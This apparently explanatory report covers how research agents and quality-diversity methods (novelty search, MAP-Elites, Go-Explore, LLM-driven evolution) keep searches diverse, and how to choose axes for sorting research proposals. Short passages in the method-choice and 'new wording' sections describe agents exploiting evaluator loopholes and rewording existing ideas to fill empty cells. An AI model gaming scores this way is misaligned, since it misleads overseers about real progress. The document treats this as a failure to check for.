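The rest of the fall is harder to explain, because dropping the request for complex drafts may have lowered scores even without any loss of diversity. In a separate test, changing the sampling temperature had no effect on the medal rate. The experiment is good evidence that telling agents to repeat themselves is harmful, but weaker evidence that making ordinary agents more diverse would help.

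Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no significant association between code diversity and results in *FML-bench*. They gave six research agents 18 machine learning problems, each with a working baseline to improve. Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 and attempted each problem three times, with 100 steps per attempt, for 324 runs. To measure diversity, they embedded the code after every valid step, grouped similar versions into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of steps. The rank correlation between this measure and the final improvement was 0.012, where 0 means no association.

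Runs that improved on the baseline early tended to finish better (a correlation of −0.291 between the step of the first improvement and the final result). Moving far from the baseline and concentrating on a few directions were also weakly associated with success. Autoresearch, a greedy agent that keeps a change only if it raises the score, achieved an average improvement of 0.192, almost as much as the best agent, The AI Scientist v2, which achieved 0.193 with a much more elaborate search. OpenEvolve, which uses MAP-Elites, produced the most clusters but stayed closest to the baseline and came fourth with 0.151.

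### What could reconcile them

Part of the answer is probably that the two teams measured diversity at different times. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured it in the first drafts, before the agents had any results. Zou and colleagues measured it over whole runs, in which diversity is partly a response to results. An agent that keeps improving one idea has good reason to stay with it, while a stuck agent has to try something else. Failure can therefore cause diversity, which would hide any benefit of diversity.

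The measures also capture different things. Replacing a decision tree with a neural network is clearly a change of approach, but a new cluster of similar code may be only a long rewrite of an existing idea, and two different ideas may share a cluster if each needs only a small edit. The agents in FML-bench averaged only about three to seven clusters per run, which leaves little variation to compare.

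A bad choice can do more harm in MLE-bench than in FML-bench. An MLE-bench agent has to build its own solution, so it can end up with nothing if every draft fails. An FML-bench agent already has a working baseline, and a failed change uses up only one of its 100 steps. Diversity is therefore more valuable as protection against failure when the agent has no baseline to fall back on.

Differences between the FML-bench problems may also hide an effect of diversity. The average improvement was around 0.9 on one problem and 0.01 on another, so a correlation across all 324 runs mostly reflects differences between problems. Comparing more and less diverse runs on the same problem would be more informative.

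Zou and colleagues divided the problems into two halves by how readily the agents' changes produced gains. Autoresearch ranked first where gains were common. Where they were rare, it ranked sixth of seven agents, including one the team built afterwards, and its average improvement was 0.035, compared with OpenEvolve's 0.062. An early first improvement predicted success only where gains were common. Where they were rare, runs that made more of their progress in the second half of the run tended to do better. The associations with distance and focus were no longer significant in either half of the problems. This division is suggestive, but the team sorted the problems using the same runs it was trying to explain.

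The added agent, AdaptiveSearch, starts greedy. If it makes almost no progress for 50 steps, it opens up to three branches, each of which must start with a different kind of mechanism. Its average improvement of 0.208 was the highest, but the lead is small given only three runs per problem. An organisation could apply the same rule to a population of agents by letting them join a project while it is producing gains and spreading them out when it stalls. The MLE-bench result suggests also starting with varied approaches on problems where a whole approach can fail.

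Both experiments measured diversity within one agent's run, not across a population, and both had an automatic score. In open-ended research, the organisation often has only the shared model's estimates of which directions are promising. Those estimates contain errors, and the top-ranked direction is likely to be overrated. Its real advantage is then smaller than it looks, so the organisation loses less than it appears to by assigning some agents to other directions.

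## How novelty search, MAP-Elites and related archive methods work

Even an accurate score can steer a search away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. You have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out, even though that looks like a step backwards. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such problems deceptive. A search that builds only on its highest-scoring candidates tends to fail on deceptive problems because it discards the low-scoring step it needs.

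### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steered the robot using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of these networks, selected some, and copied them with random changes. In the ordinary version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal, measured in a straight line.

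The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, while the real route passed through places that scored much worse. Goal-based search solved it in 3 of 40 runs, about as well as selecting networks at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search, which rewarded a network only for finishing somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40 runs, averaging 35,109 evaluations per successful run.

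Ignoring the goal helped because robots could no longer keep scoring well by finishing in dead ends. Under the goal-based score, a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal outscored one that had covered the first stretch of the real route, so the networks that had started on that route died out. Under novelty search, finishing in a dead end scored low once a few robots had done it. A robot that got slightly farther down any other corridor scored higher, and the search built on its network next.

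The maze's walls also helped novelty search, because in an enclosed maze a network can keep reaching new places only by learning to steer around obstacles, which it must also do to reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could score well on novelty by driving into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for goal-based search, and the difference was not significant. Research proposals are probably more like the open maze, since a language model can describe an unlimited number of different but useless projects.

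### The novelty score

Novelty search first describes each candidate by a few measured features, its descriptor. In the maze, the descriptor was the robot's final position. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and the search looks for neighbours in both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Suppose four candidates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 9, and k is 2. The nearest neighbours of the candidate at 9 are 7 and 8 away, so it scores 7.5. The candidate at 1 has two neighbours at a distance of 1, so it scores 1. The candidates at 0 and 2 each score 1.5. The search would therefore breed mostly from the candidate at 9.

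The archive prevents the search from cycling back through areas it has already explored. Suppose the whole population has moved to 8, 9 and 10. Without an archive, a new candidate at 1 would again score 7.5, and the search could return to where it began. If the archive still holds 0, 1 and 2, the candidate scores only 0.5.

In the maze experiment, a candidate entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold. The archive's size can be limited. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, novelty search solved the maze in all 40 runs. Another policy, used in *Quality Diversity* (2016), adds every candidate and deletes the least novel ones when the archive is full.

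### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no way of preferring a good candidate to a bad one of the same kind. MAP-Elites adds this. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, divide the space of descriptors into cells and keep the best candidate found so far in each, which they call its elite. The user chooses the descriptors and a measure of performance. The algorithm begins with some random candidates, puts each into its cell, and then repeats a short loop:

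1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Make a changed copy of the parent.
3. Evaluate the copy, which gives its performance and its descriptor.
4. Find the cell to which the descriptor belongs.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the occupant, and otherwise discard it.

For example, an archive could be a grid of AI safety proposals, with two rows for the problem (deception or oversight) and three columns for the kind of evidence (a model's internal activity, its behaviour, or a mathematical proof). A judge scores each proposal from 0 to 10. The archive starts with two proposals. One trains a classifier to detect lies from internal activity and scores 7. The other has two models debate in front of a person, who must pick the correct side, and scores 5.

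| Iteration | Parent | New proposal | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lie classifier (7) | Ask a model the same question in two wordings and compare its answers | Deception, behaviour | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Lie classifier (7) | Repeat the classifier on a larger model | Deception, internal activity | 6 | Discarded, because the occupant has 7 |
| 3 | Two wordings (4) | Compare the model's internal activity under the two wordings | Deception, internal activity | 8 | Replaces the lie classifier |

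A search that kept only the two best proposals would have immediately dropped the one that scored 4, and so lost the parent of the one that later scored 8. Mouret and Clune saw something similar when they traced the ancestry of four elites in a grid of neural networks. Most parents came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lines of descent passed through distant parts of the grid.

Because the loop picks cells with equal probability, an archive with 20 filled cells gives each elite about 5% of the attempts, however high its score. This strongly counteracts the crowding that occurs when 97 of 100 agents choose one project. But if that project is much better than the rest, starting 95% of the attempts from other projects is wasteful.

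Keeping only one candidate per cell can also block progress within that cell, when the only path to a better candidate goes through a worse one of the same kind. *Quality Diversity* tested a version of MAP-Elites that added a second slot to each cell, where a candidate that lost to the elite still had a 30% chance of being saved. With the robots' final positions as descriptors, this version got significantly farther than the original in the study's two harder mazes.

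The number of cells grows quickly with the number of descriptors. Five descriptors with ten intervals each make 100,000 cells. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that evolves programs, can use a variant that lets the user set the number of cells directly. The variant spreads that many points through the descriptor space and assigns each candidate to the nearest point.

### Coverage and QD-score

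Coverage is the share of cells that contain a candidate. In the example, it rises from 2 of 6 to 3 of 6 in the first iteration and then stays there. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that can be filled, since some combinations of features may not exist.

The QD-score adds up the performance of all the elites:

$$\mathrm{QD} = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} f(\text{elite of } c)$$

In the example, the QD-score starts at 7 + 5 = 12, rises to 16 with the first new proposal, doesn't change in the second iteration, and ends at 17. The QD-score rises with both new kinds of proposals and better proposals of a known kind, so it can't distinguish ten elites with a score of 2 from two elites with a score of 10. It's therefore best to report coverage as well. The QD-score also depends on the grid, because finer cells let the archive keep more near-copies of the same idea, so it can only be used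 to compare searches on the same grid.

A search can fill every cell of its archive and still fail. *Quality Diversity* reports 20 runs of MAP-Elites on a fairly easy maze, with 1,024 cells for the directions in which the robot drove and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored above 950,000. Three filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their cells held robots that only drove around inside the trap at the start. An archive of research proposals could fail the same way, with one weak proposal under every heading.

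*GAE* (2026) notes that the QD-score can never fall under the MAP-Elites rule, because a candidate replaces an occupant only if it scores higher. This guarantee applies only to the recorded scores, which contain the judge's errors. If the judge gives a mediocre proposal an 8 by mistake, that proposal will keep out of its cell every later proposal correctly scored at 7. An organisation that relies on a noisy judge should therefore rescore the occupants from time to time.

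### Novelty search with local competition

The related methods change one or two steps of the MAP-Elites loop. In novelty search with local competition, which is older than MAP-Elites, a candidate competes on performance only with its nearest neighbours, rather than within a cell. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives each candidate two scores, its novelty and the number of its nearest neighbours that perform worse.

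Suppose that the candidates at 0, 1, 2 and 9 have performances of 6, 8, 5 and 4. With k = 2, their scores are as follows:

| Position | Performance | Novelty | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 0 |

The algorithm prefers candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on both scores. The candidate at 2 loses to the one at 0, which is equally novel and beats more neighbours. The candidate at 9 performs worse than the one at 2 but survives because of its novelty.

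Lehman and Stanley used this method to evolve simulated creatures, with height, mass and number of moving joints as descriptors and distance travelled as performance. Novelty alone produced many body shapes, but none could move effectively. Rewarding both novelty and performance relative to the whole population produced the fastest creatures, but typically only one body plan. Local competition made the best use of the different body shapes, and a typical run ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures. But its best creatures were slower than those from whole-population competition, because some of the search went into shapes that would never be fast.

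Mouret and Clune object that the neighbours may be very different from the candidate, especially early in a run. This happens in the example, where the candidate at 9 competes with candidates at distances of 7 and 8. In MAP-Elites, a candidate competes only within its own cell. In Mouret and Clune's own comparison on neural networks, which they called preliminary, MAP-Elites did better on both diversity and performance.

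### Island models

An island model runs several copies of the loop, each with its own population, and occasionally copies good candidates between islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that systems use islands to avoid premature convergence, in which an early success takes over the whole population before the search has tried much else. With islands, an early success can take over only one island's population until candidates are next copied between islands.

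*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for document search, combines islands with MAP-Elites. Each island has its own grid, and a new program starts on its parent's island. At fixed intervals, the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands. A program can migrate only once, because otherwise one strong program would gradually spread to every island.

In classical evolution, random mutations make separate islands drift apart. Islands that all use the same language model are much less likely to drift apart, because they share the model's prior even when they are isolated.

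### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (2019) changes the second step of the loop, in which MAP-Elites makes a changed copy of an elite and evaluates it from the beginning. Go-Explore instead stores situations that the search has reached, together with the actions that led to each. It picks a stored situation, returns to it without trying anything new on the way, and then explores from there. The archive stores the result if the search reaches a new cell, or a known cell by a better path.

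Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, designed Go-Explore to address two failures of earlier exploration methods. Those methods could lose track of a promising place, or fail to get back to it because the random actions meant for exploring disrupted the journey. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which rewards players only after long sequences of correct moves, Go-Explore reached an average score of 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for the average human.

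Research also has long sequences of this kind. An agent may spend two days cleaning data and getting an experiment to run before it can try anything interesting. If the archive stores the code, data and intermediate results, later agents can start from there. With an archive of written proposals, each agent would have to repeat that work. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the search becomes inefficient if every slightly different situation has its own cell, and that it can't explore at all if all situations share one.

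### A price on similarity

A population can also manage without cells or local competition. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, choose survivors by minimizing

$$F = \langle E \rangle - T H$$

where ⟨E⟩ is the candidates' average error, H is a measure of how different they are, and T sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for more diversity. (T has nothing to do with a language model's sampling temperature.) They prove that in one version of the method, which allows duplicates, setting T to zero fills the whole population with copies of the best candidate after the first update. Compared with MAP-Elites, this gives the user direct control over the trade-off. However, no kind of proposal has a guaranteed place, so an unusual one can still disappear if its score is bad enough.

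### When a language model writes the variations

In the maze experiments, each mutation randomly changed or added connections in a neural network. Random changes to the text of a research proposal would almost always produce nonsense, so mutation can instead be done by giving a language model one archive entry and asking for a changed version. Ogawa and Mori's method also uses a prompt for crossover, which combines several parents, by including several entries.

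OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, is a typical example. According to *GAE*, it samples a parent from its archive and builds a prompt from the parent's code and several of the best programs found so far. The model then returns a rewritten program or a list of edits. An evaluator tests the result in stages, and the new program enters the archive if it is the best found so far for its cell. The other programs in the prompt serve as inspiration. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) points out that they don't affect which parent the system selects.

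Inspirations, the earlier algorithms shown in the prompt, can still make the results more alike. DeepEvolve, the system described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), puts five of them into each prompt by default and always includes the current best. It also selects the best algorithm on the current island as the parent 70% of the time. If the inspirations influence the model, the current best algorithm partly shapes every new candidate, even when the candidate's parent comes from a remote cell.

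The shared prior shapes the first candidates, each later variation and often the scores, since the judge may be the same model. Lehman and Stanley's maze search began with small networks and gradually added to them, so it tried simple behaviour before complicated behaviour. A language model instead tends to produce its most probable ideas first.

An archive can still help the model fill cells that it rarely fills when writing from scratch. Suppose that the model, without the archive, produces a proposal for a certain cell once in 10,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the cell is filled is about 10%. Now suppose that the chance per attempt rises to one in 100 when the prompt contains a proposal from a neighbouring cell. If the neighbour is one of 20 filled cells, the loop picks it once in 20 attempts, so the overall chance per attempt is one in 2,000, and the chance that the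 cell is filled after 1,000 attempts is 39%. If the neighbouring proposal didn't affect what the model wrote, the archive would only sort ideas that the model would have produced anyway.

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, warn that one model's blind spots become permanent gaps in the archive. They used MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The model changed a program from the archive in 90% of calls and wrote a new one in the other 10%. A single search filled 63.0% of the archive's cells on average. They also split the same number of calls among four parallel searches, or islands, that exchanged their best programs. Together, the islands filled 59.0% of the cells when they all used the same model and 80.6% when they used different models. These averages come from few runs, but they suggest that islands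 don't widen the search much by themselves.

Searches that use language models also need smaller grids, because each attempt costs far more. The runs in *Quality Diversity* evaluated between 250,000 and a million candidates. In a large collection of runs with language models, each run had 100 iterations. On a grid of 100 cells, that is one attempt per cell on average, so most elites would be the first candidate to land in their cell. Five islands, each with its own 100-cell grid, would have 500 cells to fill. An organisation that can afford 1,000 proposals and wants about 20 attempts per cell should use about 50 cells in total.

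### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and what followed

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) made this combination well known. It used a language model to write programs for mathematical problems, ran the programs to score them, and kept them in a database divided into islands. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the same basic loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a generator, which mutates some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies. AlphaEvolve's developers said that MAP-Elites and island models had inspired its database but, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), gave no further details. OpenEvolve's developers therefore had to work out their own version, in which each island has a grid.

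Many other systems have appeared since. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvolve with three of them. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that aren't novel enough and switches between models. GEPA has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts to guide later ones, and EvoX changes its search strategy during the run.

Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and used a model to label every edit with one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels mostly agreed with a human's. The most frequent type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers in a program but not its method. Changes to a program's overall design were much more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.

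About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines the same run had deleted earlier. This resembles the circling that an archive is supposed to prevent, but the archives in these systems compare whole programs, so a deleted line can return in a program that counts as new. Most of the effort in a typical run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program, whose line of descent was only about four to six steps long.

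These results show that a rising score, or even a grid that is filling up, is poor evidence that a search has found new approaches. They don't show that the systems failed at their task, since tuning is often a sensible way to raise a score. A filling grid is especially poor evidence in systems like OpenEvolve, which typically sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. A long rewrite of one idea can fill a new cell there, so the choice of descriptors determines what kind of diversity the archive preserves.

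### Choosing a method

MAP-Elites is the natural first choice when automatic scoring takes little compute, because it can then make many attempts per cell and return a usable set of alternatives. A search that makes thousands of attempts will probably find any loophole in the score, so the score needs safeguards. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to review new programs and reject those that exploit the evaluator.

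When a full experiment takes days, the organisation has to decide which proposals should get one. OpenEvolve's staged evaluator suggests a way to choose. A quick test removes the obvious failures, and only proposals that look good enough to win their cell go on to the full experiment. The quick test then determines most of what survives, so it's worth occasionally running the full experiment on a few rejected proposals to check whether the test was right to reject them.

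Without any score, only plain novelty search still works as designed. When being different has nothing to do with being good, it tends to produce results like the simulated creatures that couldn't move. A minimum standard helps, such as requiring each proposal to state a testable prediction and fit the available budget. This restores some of the constraint that the outer walls provided in the maze, without ranking the proposals that pass.

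| Score available | Method to start with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and automatic | MAP-Elites, with islands if one early success tends to take over | The archive fills with retuned versions of one idea, or with candidates that exploit the score |
| Cheap, but runs keep stalling at the same point | Novelty search with local competition | Effort goes into kinds of candidate that can never be good, so the best one may be worse |
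| Slow | MAP-Elites with few cells and a quick test before the full one | Errors in the quick test decide what survives, and most cells get too few attempts |
| Slow, with expensive preparation | Go-Explore, starting from saved work | A mistake in the saved work carries over to everything built on it |
| None | Novelty search with a minimum standard | Proposals become stranger without becoming more useful |

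## Choosing the axes on which research directions are sorted

The maze robot's descriptor was its final position, which a simulator can measure exactly. A research proposal has no such coordinates, so someone has to decide which differences between proposals matter.

### Axes that people choose

People can set the axes themselves. Obvious choices are the problem, the method, the type of evidence and the time to a first result.

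Research agents probably most need pressure to vary their research questions. The agents that Tang and Yang studied varied their methods far more than their questions, so an archive sorted by method alone would mostly reward variety that agents already produce. Method is still a useful axis, because different methods tend to fail for different reasons.

Sorting by type of evidence helps when an organisation wants to check results against one another, since a flaw in a behavioural test is unlikely to affect a mathematical proof. Sorting by time to result keeps slow projects from competing with ones that will have results next week.

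Defining the categories on each axis takes work. Chen and colleagues started with 11 kinds of research opportunity and 9 kinds of method, drawn from American funding agencies' guidance on research proposals. They then tried to label 150 papers, with an "other" option for anything that didn't fit. They merged near-duplicates, split labels that mixed motivation with method, and dropped those tied to one field, which left seven categories on each axis. These axes would suit an archive well, because models' ideas cluster heavily on them and human papers don't.

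*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out that hand-made axes depend on expertise and may miss important relationships. Researchers may also choose axes just because they are easy to measure. *LoongFlow* (2025), a paper on evolving programs, gives code length and cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of separate paths through a program) as example axes. A computer can measure both exactly, but an agent can raise both by adding branches that do nothing.

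### Labels from a language model

A language model usually assigns the labels, even when people wrote the categories, so that people don't have to read thousands of proposals. This practice goes back to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* by Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023). They ran MAP-Elites on short texts and used language models to write variations and judge both the quality and the kind of each text. For opinions about eating vegetables, they asked a model whether each text was positive or negative and used the probabilities of the two answers to place it in one of 20 bins. They made the bins narrower towards the ends of the scale because equal steps in probability didn't match equal changes in the text.

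For poems, GPT-4 chose the closest match from five genres and from five tones, which made a grid of 25 cells. It also rated each poem's quality from 1 to 10. After 200 iterations, the archive had a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of the starting poem.

Some cells, including ones for limericks, stayed empty. Bradley and colleagues therefore tried naming a random genre and tone in each rewriting prompt. This method scored about the same as asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, although the archive did better with an older version of GPT-4. With a capable model, much of the benefit may come from writing down the list of cells. An organisation should try asking directly for a proposal in each cell before it builds anything more elaborate.

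Later systems have the model do more of this work. In *EliteReplay* (2026), which concerns database queries, a separate model describes solutions already known to be correct, builds a vocabulary of approaches from them, and assigns each new query to one of those approaches. The model is told to describe a query's structure, never its wording or formatting. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a model also proposes the axes. It easily produces axes that seem relevant, but it is hard to find one that both drives exploration and gives useful variety, so the system tries several in turn. *IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to research ideas themselves.

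If the shared model writes both the categories and the proposals, the categories will probably have many of the same gaps as the proposals. Taking the categories from human papers and funding guidance, as Chen and colleagues did, at least gives the archive some cells that the model wouldn't have named.

### Embeddings and learned descriptors

Embeddings can be used to sort research directions without anyone having to name the axes. Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) evolve complete optimization algorithms in *ATLAS* and cluster them by embeddings of their names, descriptions and code. When they inspected good algorithms from different clusters, they found that the main construction or search method differed. But they caution that programs with similar embeddings don't necessarily behave similarly when run.

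ATLAS recomputes its clusters as the archive grows. This makes room for new kinds of algorithm, but coverage figures from before and after a recomputation refer to different cells. The method in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by reducing each embedding to two numbers with a projection fitted once to 1,000 reference texts. It also adds explicit features, such as whether a program is iterative or recursive.

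Robotics researchers also use learned descriptors. One method, AURORA, trains an encoder to compress the sensor data from solutions it has already found, and uses the compressed values as the descriptor. This is hard to apply to a proposal, which has no such data until somebody runs the experiment. An encoder trained only on the agents' own work is also not trained to preserve differences that never appear in that work.

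*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested whether empty regions of an embedding map mark research opportunities, using video games, patent applications and computer-science papers. One test divided a map of older items into cells and checked which cells grew fastest afterwards. For games and papers, three measures of how sparse a cell was did not improve a forecast based on where recent items already were. Growth reflects what people chose to work on, so a sparse cell could still hold a good idea that everyone neglected, but its sparseness is not evidence that it does. Language models also had trouble targeting gaps. When the prompt contained a gap's nearest existing items, the new text moved towards those items, and it did the same when the neighbours of a different gap were substituted.

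### Comparing finished work

Once there are results, an organisation can sort work by what it does. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) compare algorithms by the sequence of intermediate solutions each one passes through, stretching the sequences where necessary so that a slow algorithm can match a fast one. They tested the method on pairs of algorithms chosen to separate the wording of the code from its behaviour. The table compares the method's average similarity scores with those of an ordinary embedding model.

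| Pair of algorithms | Embedding similarity | Similarity of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar code, different steps, same result | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Similar code, different steps, different result | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps, same result | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Different code, different steps, same result | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The embedding model rates two different algorithms with similar code as more alike than two versions of the same algorithm written differently. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, changing a single function makes a route planner visit the farthest place next instead of the nearest, but barely changes the code. The clusters of code embeddings that Zou and colleagues counted may therefore have been a poor guide to real differences in approach. Zhang and Lu added their own measure to FunSearch and a similar system, and both did better on three design tasks, but the measure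 only works for algorithms that build or improve a solution in steps.

A pass-or-fail record can be used more widely. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes each language model in its archive by which test tasks it solves, without defining any niches in advance. Methods of detecting deception could be described the same way. If one method catches the first four of eight test cases and another catches the last four, they have equal scores but opposite records, and an organisation would want both.

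These comparisons come too late to help decide which proposals deserve an experiment, but they can show whether the labels on the proposals were useful. If finished projects from different cells have nearly identical records, the labels separated projects that were described differently but carried out in much the same way.

### How many cells a budget can fill

On a grid, the number of cells is the product of the number of levels on each axis:

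$$k = \prod_{i=1}^{d} n_i$$

With five levels per axis, each further axis multiplies the grid by five.

| Axes with five levels each | Cells | Attempts per cell from 1,000 proposals | Proposals needed for 20 attempts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 500 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.6 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.32 | 62,500 |

Few research budgets are large enough to fill 3,125 cells. A thousand proposals could fill at most 32% of them. If the proposals were placed at random, about 856 would be the first in their cell and would enter the archive without competing against an existing entry. The archive would then keep most of what the agents wrote, with little selection for quality.

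The usual remedy is the variant of MAP-Elites that CodeEvolve can use. It fixes the number of cells in advance and assigns each candidate to the nearest centre. To place the centres, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, start with k random centres and many more random points in the descriptor space. They assign every point to its nearest centre, move each centre to the average of its points, and repeat until the centres are well spread.

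This takes fewer attempts because the cells are coarser. Fifty cells would each cover an average of 62.5 of the 3,125 combinations, so quite different proposals would have to compete for the same cell. Labels with no natural order, such as deception and oversight, also need a defined distance so that proposals can be matched to the nearest centre. One option is to count the axes on which two proposals differ.

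When cells are defined in an embedding space, their centres should come from real proposals rather than random points. Aguilar Martín found that the descriptions of two games typically had a cosine similarity of 0.41, while the similarity between two random directions in the same space was within a few hundredths of zero. Random centres would therefore all be almost equally far from any given proposal, and a small change in wording could move the proposal to another cell.

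Starting with two axes defined by hand is usually better. Chen and colleagues' seven-by-seven scheme has 49 cells, which suits a budget of 1,000 proposals. An organisation can record other features without using them to divide the archive.

### New wording for an old idea

When agents are rewarded for filling empty cells, often the easiest way to earn the reward is to reword an idea they already have. Suppose the archive contains a project that trains a classifier to detect lies from a model's internal activity, and the cell for mathematical proofs about deception is empty. An agent could propose "a formal theory of deceptive representations" whose only concrete step is to train the same classifier. Filling the cell with this proposal would raise coverage without adding a new project.

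The number of filled cells can grow while the planned experiments stay the same. To check for this, someone can reduce each proposal to its data, its intervention, its measurement and the result that would count against it. A person or a different model then judges whether pairs of proposals from different cells would need different experiments. If 40 filled cells contain only 15 distinct experiments, the organisation has 15 research directions.

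Labelling only this reduced plan from the start, without the title and the pitch, reduces what can be gained by rewording. The instruction in *EliteReplay* to ignore wording and formatting has the same purpose, but may not be enough alone. When Bradley and colleagues replaced the judging model with embedding similarity, the texts with the highest quality scores closely resembled the phrase used to measure relevance, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

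### Labels that change

A model may put the same proposal in a different cell when asked again. Suppose it gives a proposal its usual label 90% of the time on each axis, independently. It then puts the proposal in its usual cell 81% of the time with two axes, but only 59% of the time with five. These errors can fill otherwise empty cells. If agents submit ten near-copies of one proposal to a two-axis archive, there is an 88% chance that the model puts at least one in the wrong cell.

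The judge's consistency can be checked by having it relabel a shuffled sample of stored proposals in new sessions, with the original labels hidden. *AutoQD* (2025) describes a similar test for simulated robots, which measures how much a controller's descriptor varies across repeated measurements. If the judge's labels vary too much, taking the majority of three labels raises 90% reliability to about 97% if the errors are independent.

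For ordered axes, asking for comparisons may help. *SciDER* (2026) reports that a model's absolute scores for research ideas drift between runs and that asking for a ranking cancels this drift. A judge could likewise estimate a proposal's time to result by placing it between reference projects of known length.

A judge can be consistent and still wrong, so people should label part of the sample too. Bradley and colleagues did this with six annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each text. The model agreed with an individual annotator 73% of the time, as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Agreement rose to 82% on texts where both annotators had chosen the same category, and to 95% when that category wasn't "neutral", so most of the disagreement was about borderline texts. Agreement also depended on the labelling prompt. In a small test on story genres, adding two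 worked examples lowered agreement with people from 80% to 50%.

Raw agreement can look impressive when most proposals share one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 73% above corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, since the agreement expected by chance is roughly a third. Chen and colleagues report 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods, so a model can apply research categories quite reliably. But they measured this on the 150 papers they had used to design the categories, and agreement on new proposals is probably lower.

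### Axes unrelated to success or failure

Stable labels can still sort proposals by differences that don't matter. An archive sorted by proposal length and number of citations would be easy to fill, but its proposals could all depend on the same faulty dataset. This problem becomes visible when projects from different cells succeed and fail together for the same reason, and the portfolio argument for diversity then no longer applies.

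Vassiliades and colleagues object to coverage and the QD-score because neither measures whether an archive has the right kind of diversity for the task. They instead evaluate archives by changing the conditions after the search. In their maze experiment, robots evolved in an open arena with many routes to the goal. The team then checked whether any controller in each archive could still reach the goal in 16 versions of the arena, each with only one route open.

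A research organisation can run a version of this test on paper. It could suppose that access to models' internal activity disappears, that a key dataset turns out to be contaminated, or that the computing budget halves, and count how many good proposals would still be workable in each case. Repeating the test on archives built with different axes but the same number of proposals would show which axes protect against the failures it cares about. After running experiments, it can also record why each project failed and check whether the reasons differ between cells.

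### Directions with no cell

GPT-4 had to assign each poem to the closest of five genres, so it would have labelled a free-verse poem as a haiku, a hymn or another genre on the list. All 25 cells could be full with none for free verse. Similarly, if an archive's only categories of evidence are internal activity, behaviour and proofs, a proposal to interview engineers about when they ignore safety alarms would probably be classed as "behaviour". It would then be kept only if it was rated higher than the best behavioural test of a model.

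A missing axis can also make the search neglect something important. Bradley and colleagues evolved stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by which of the two was the hero. Many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

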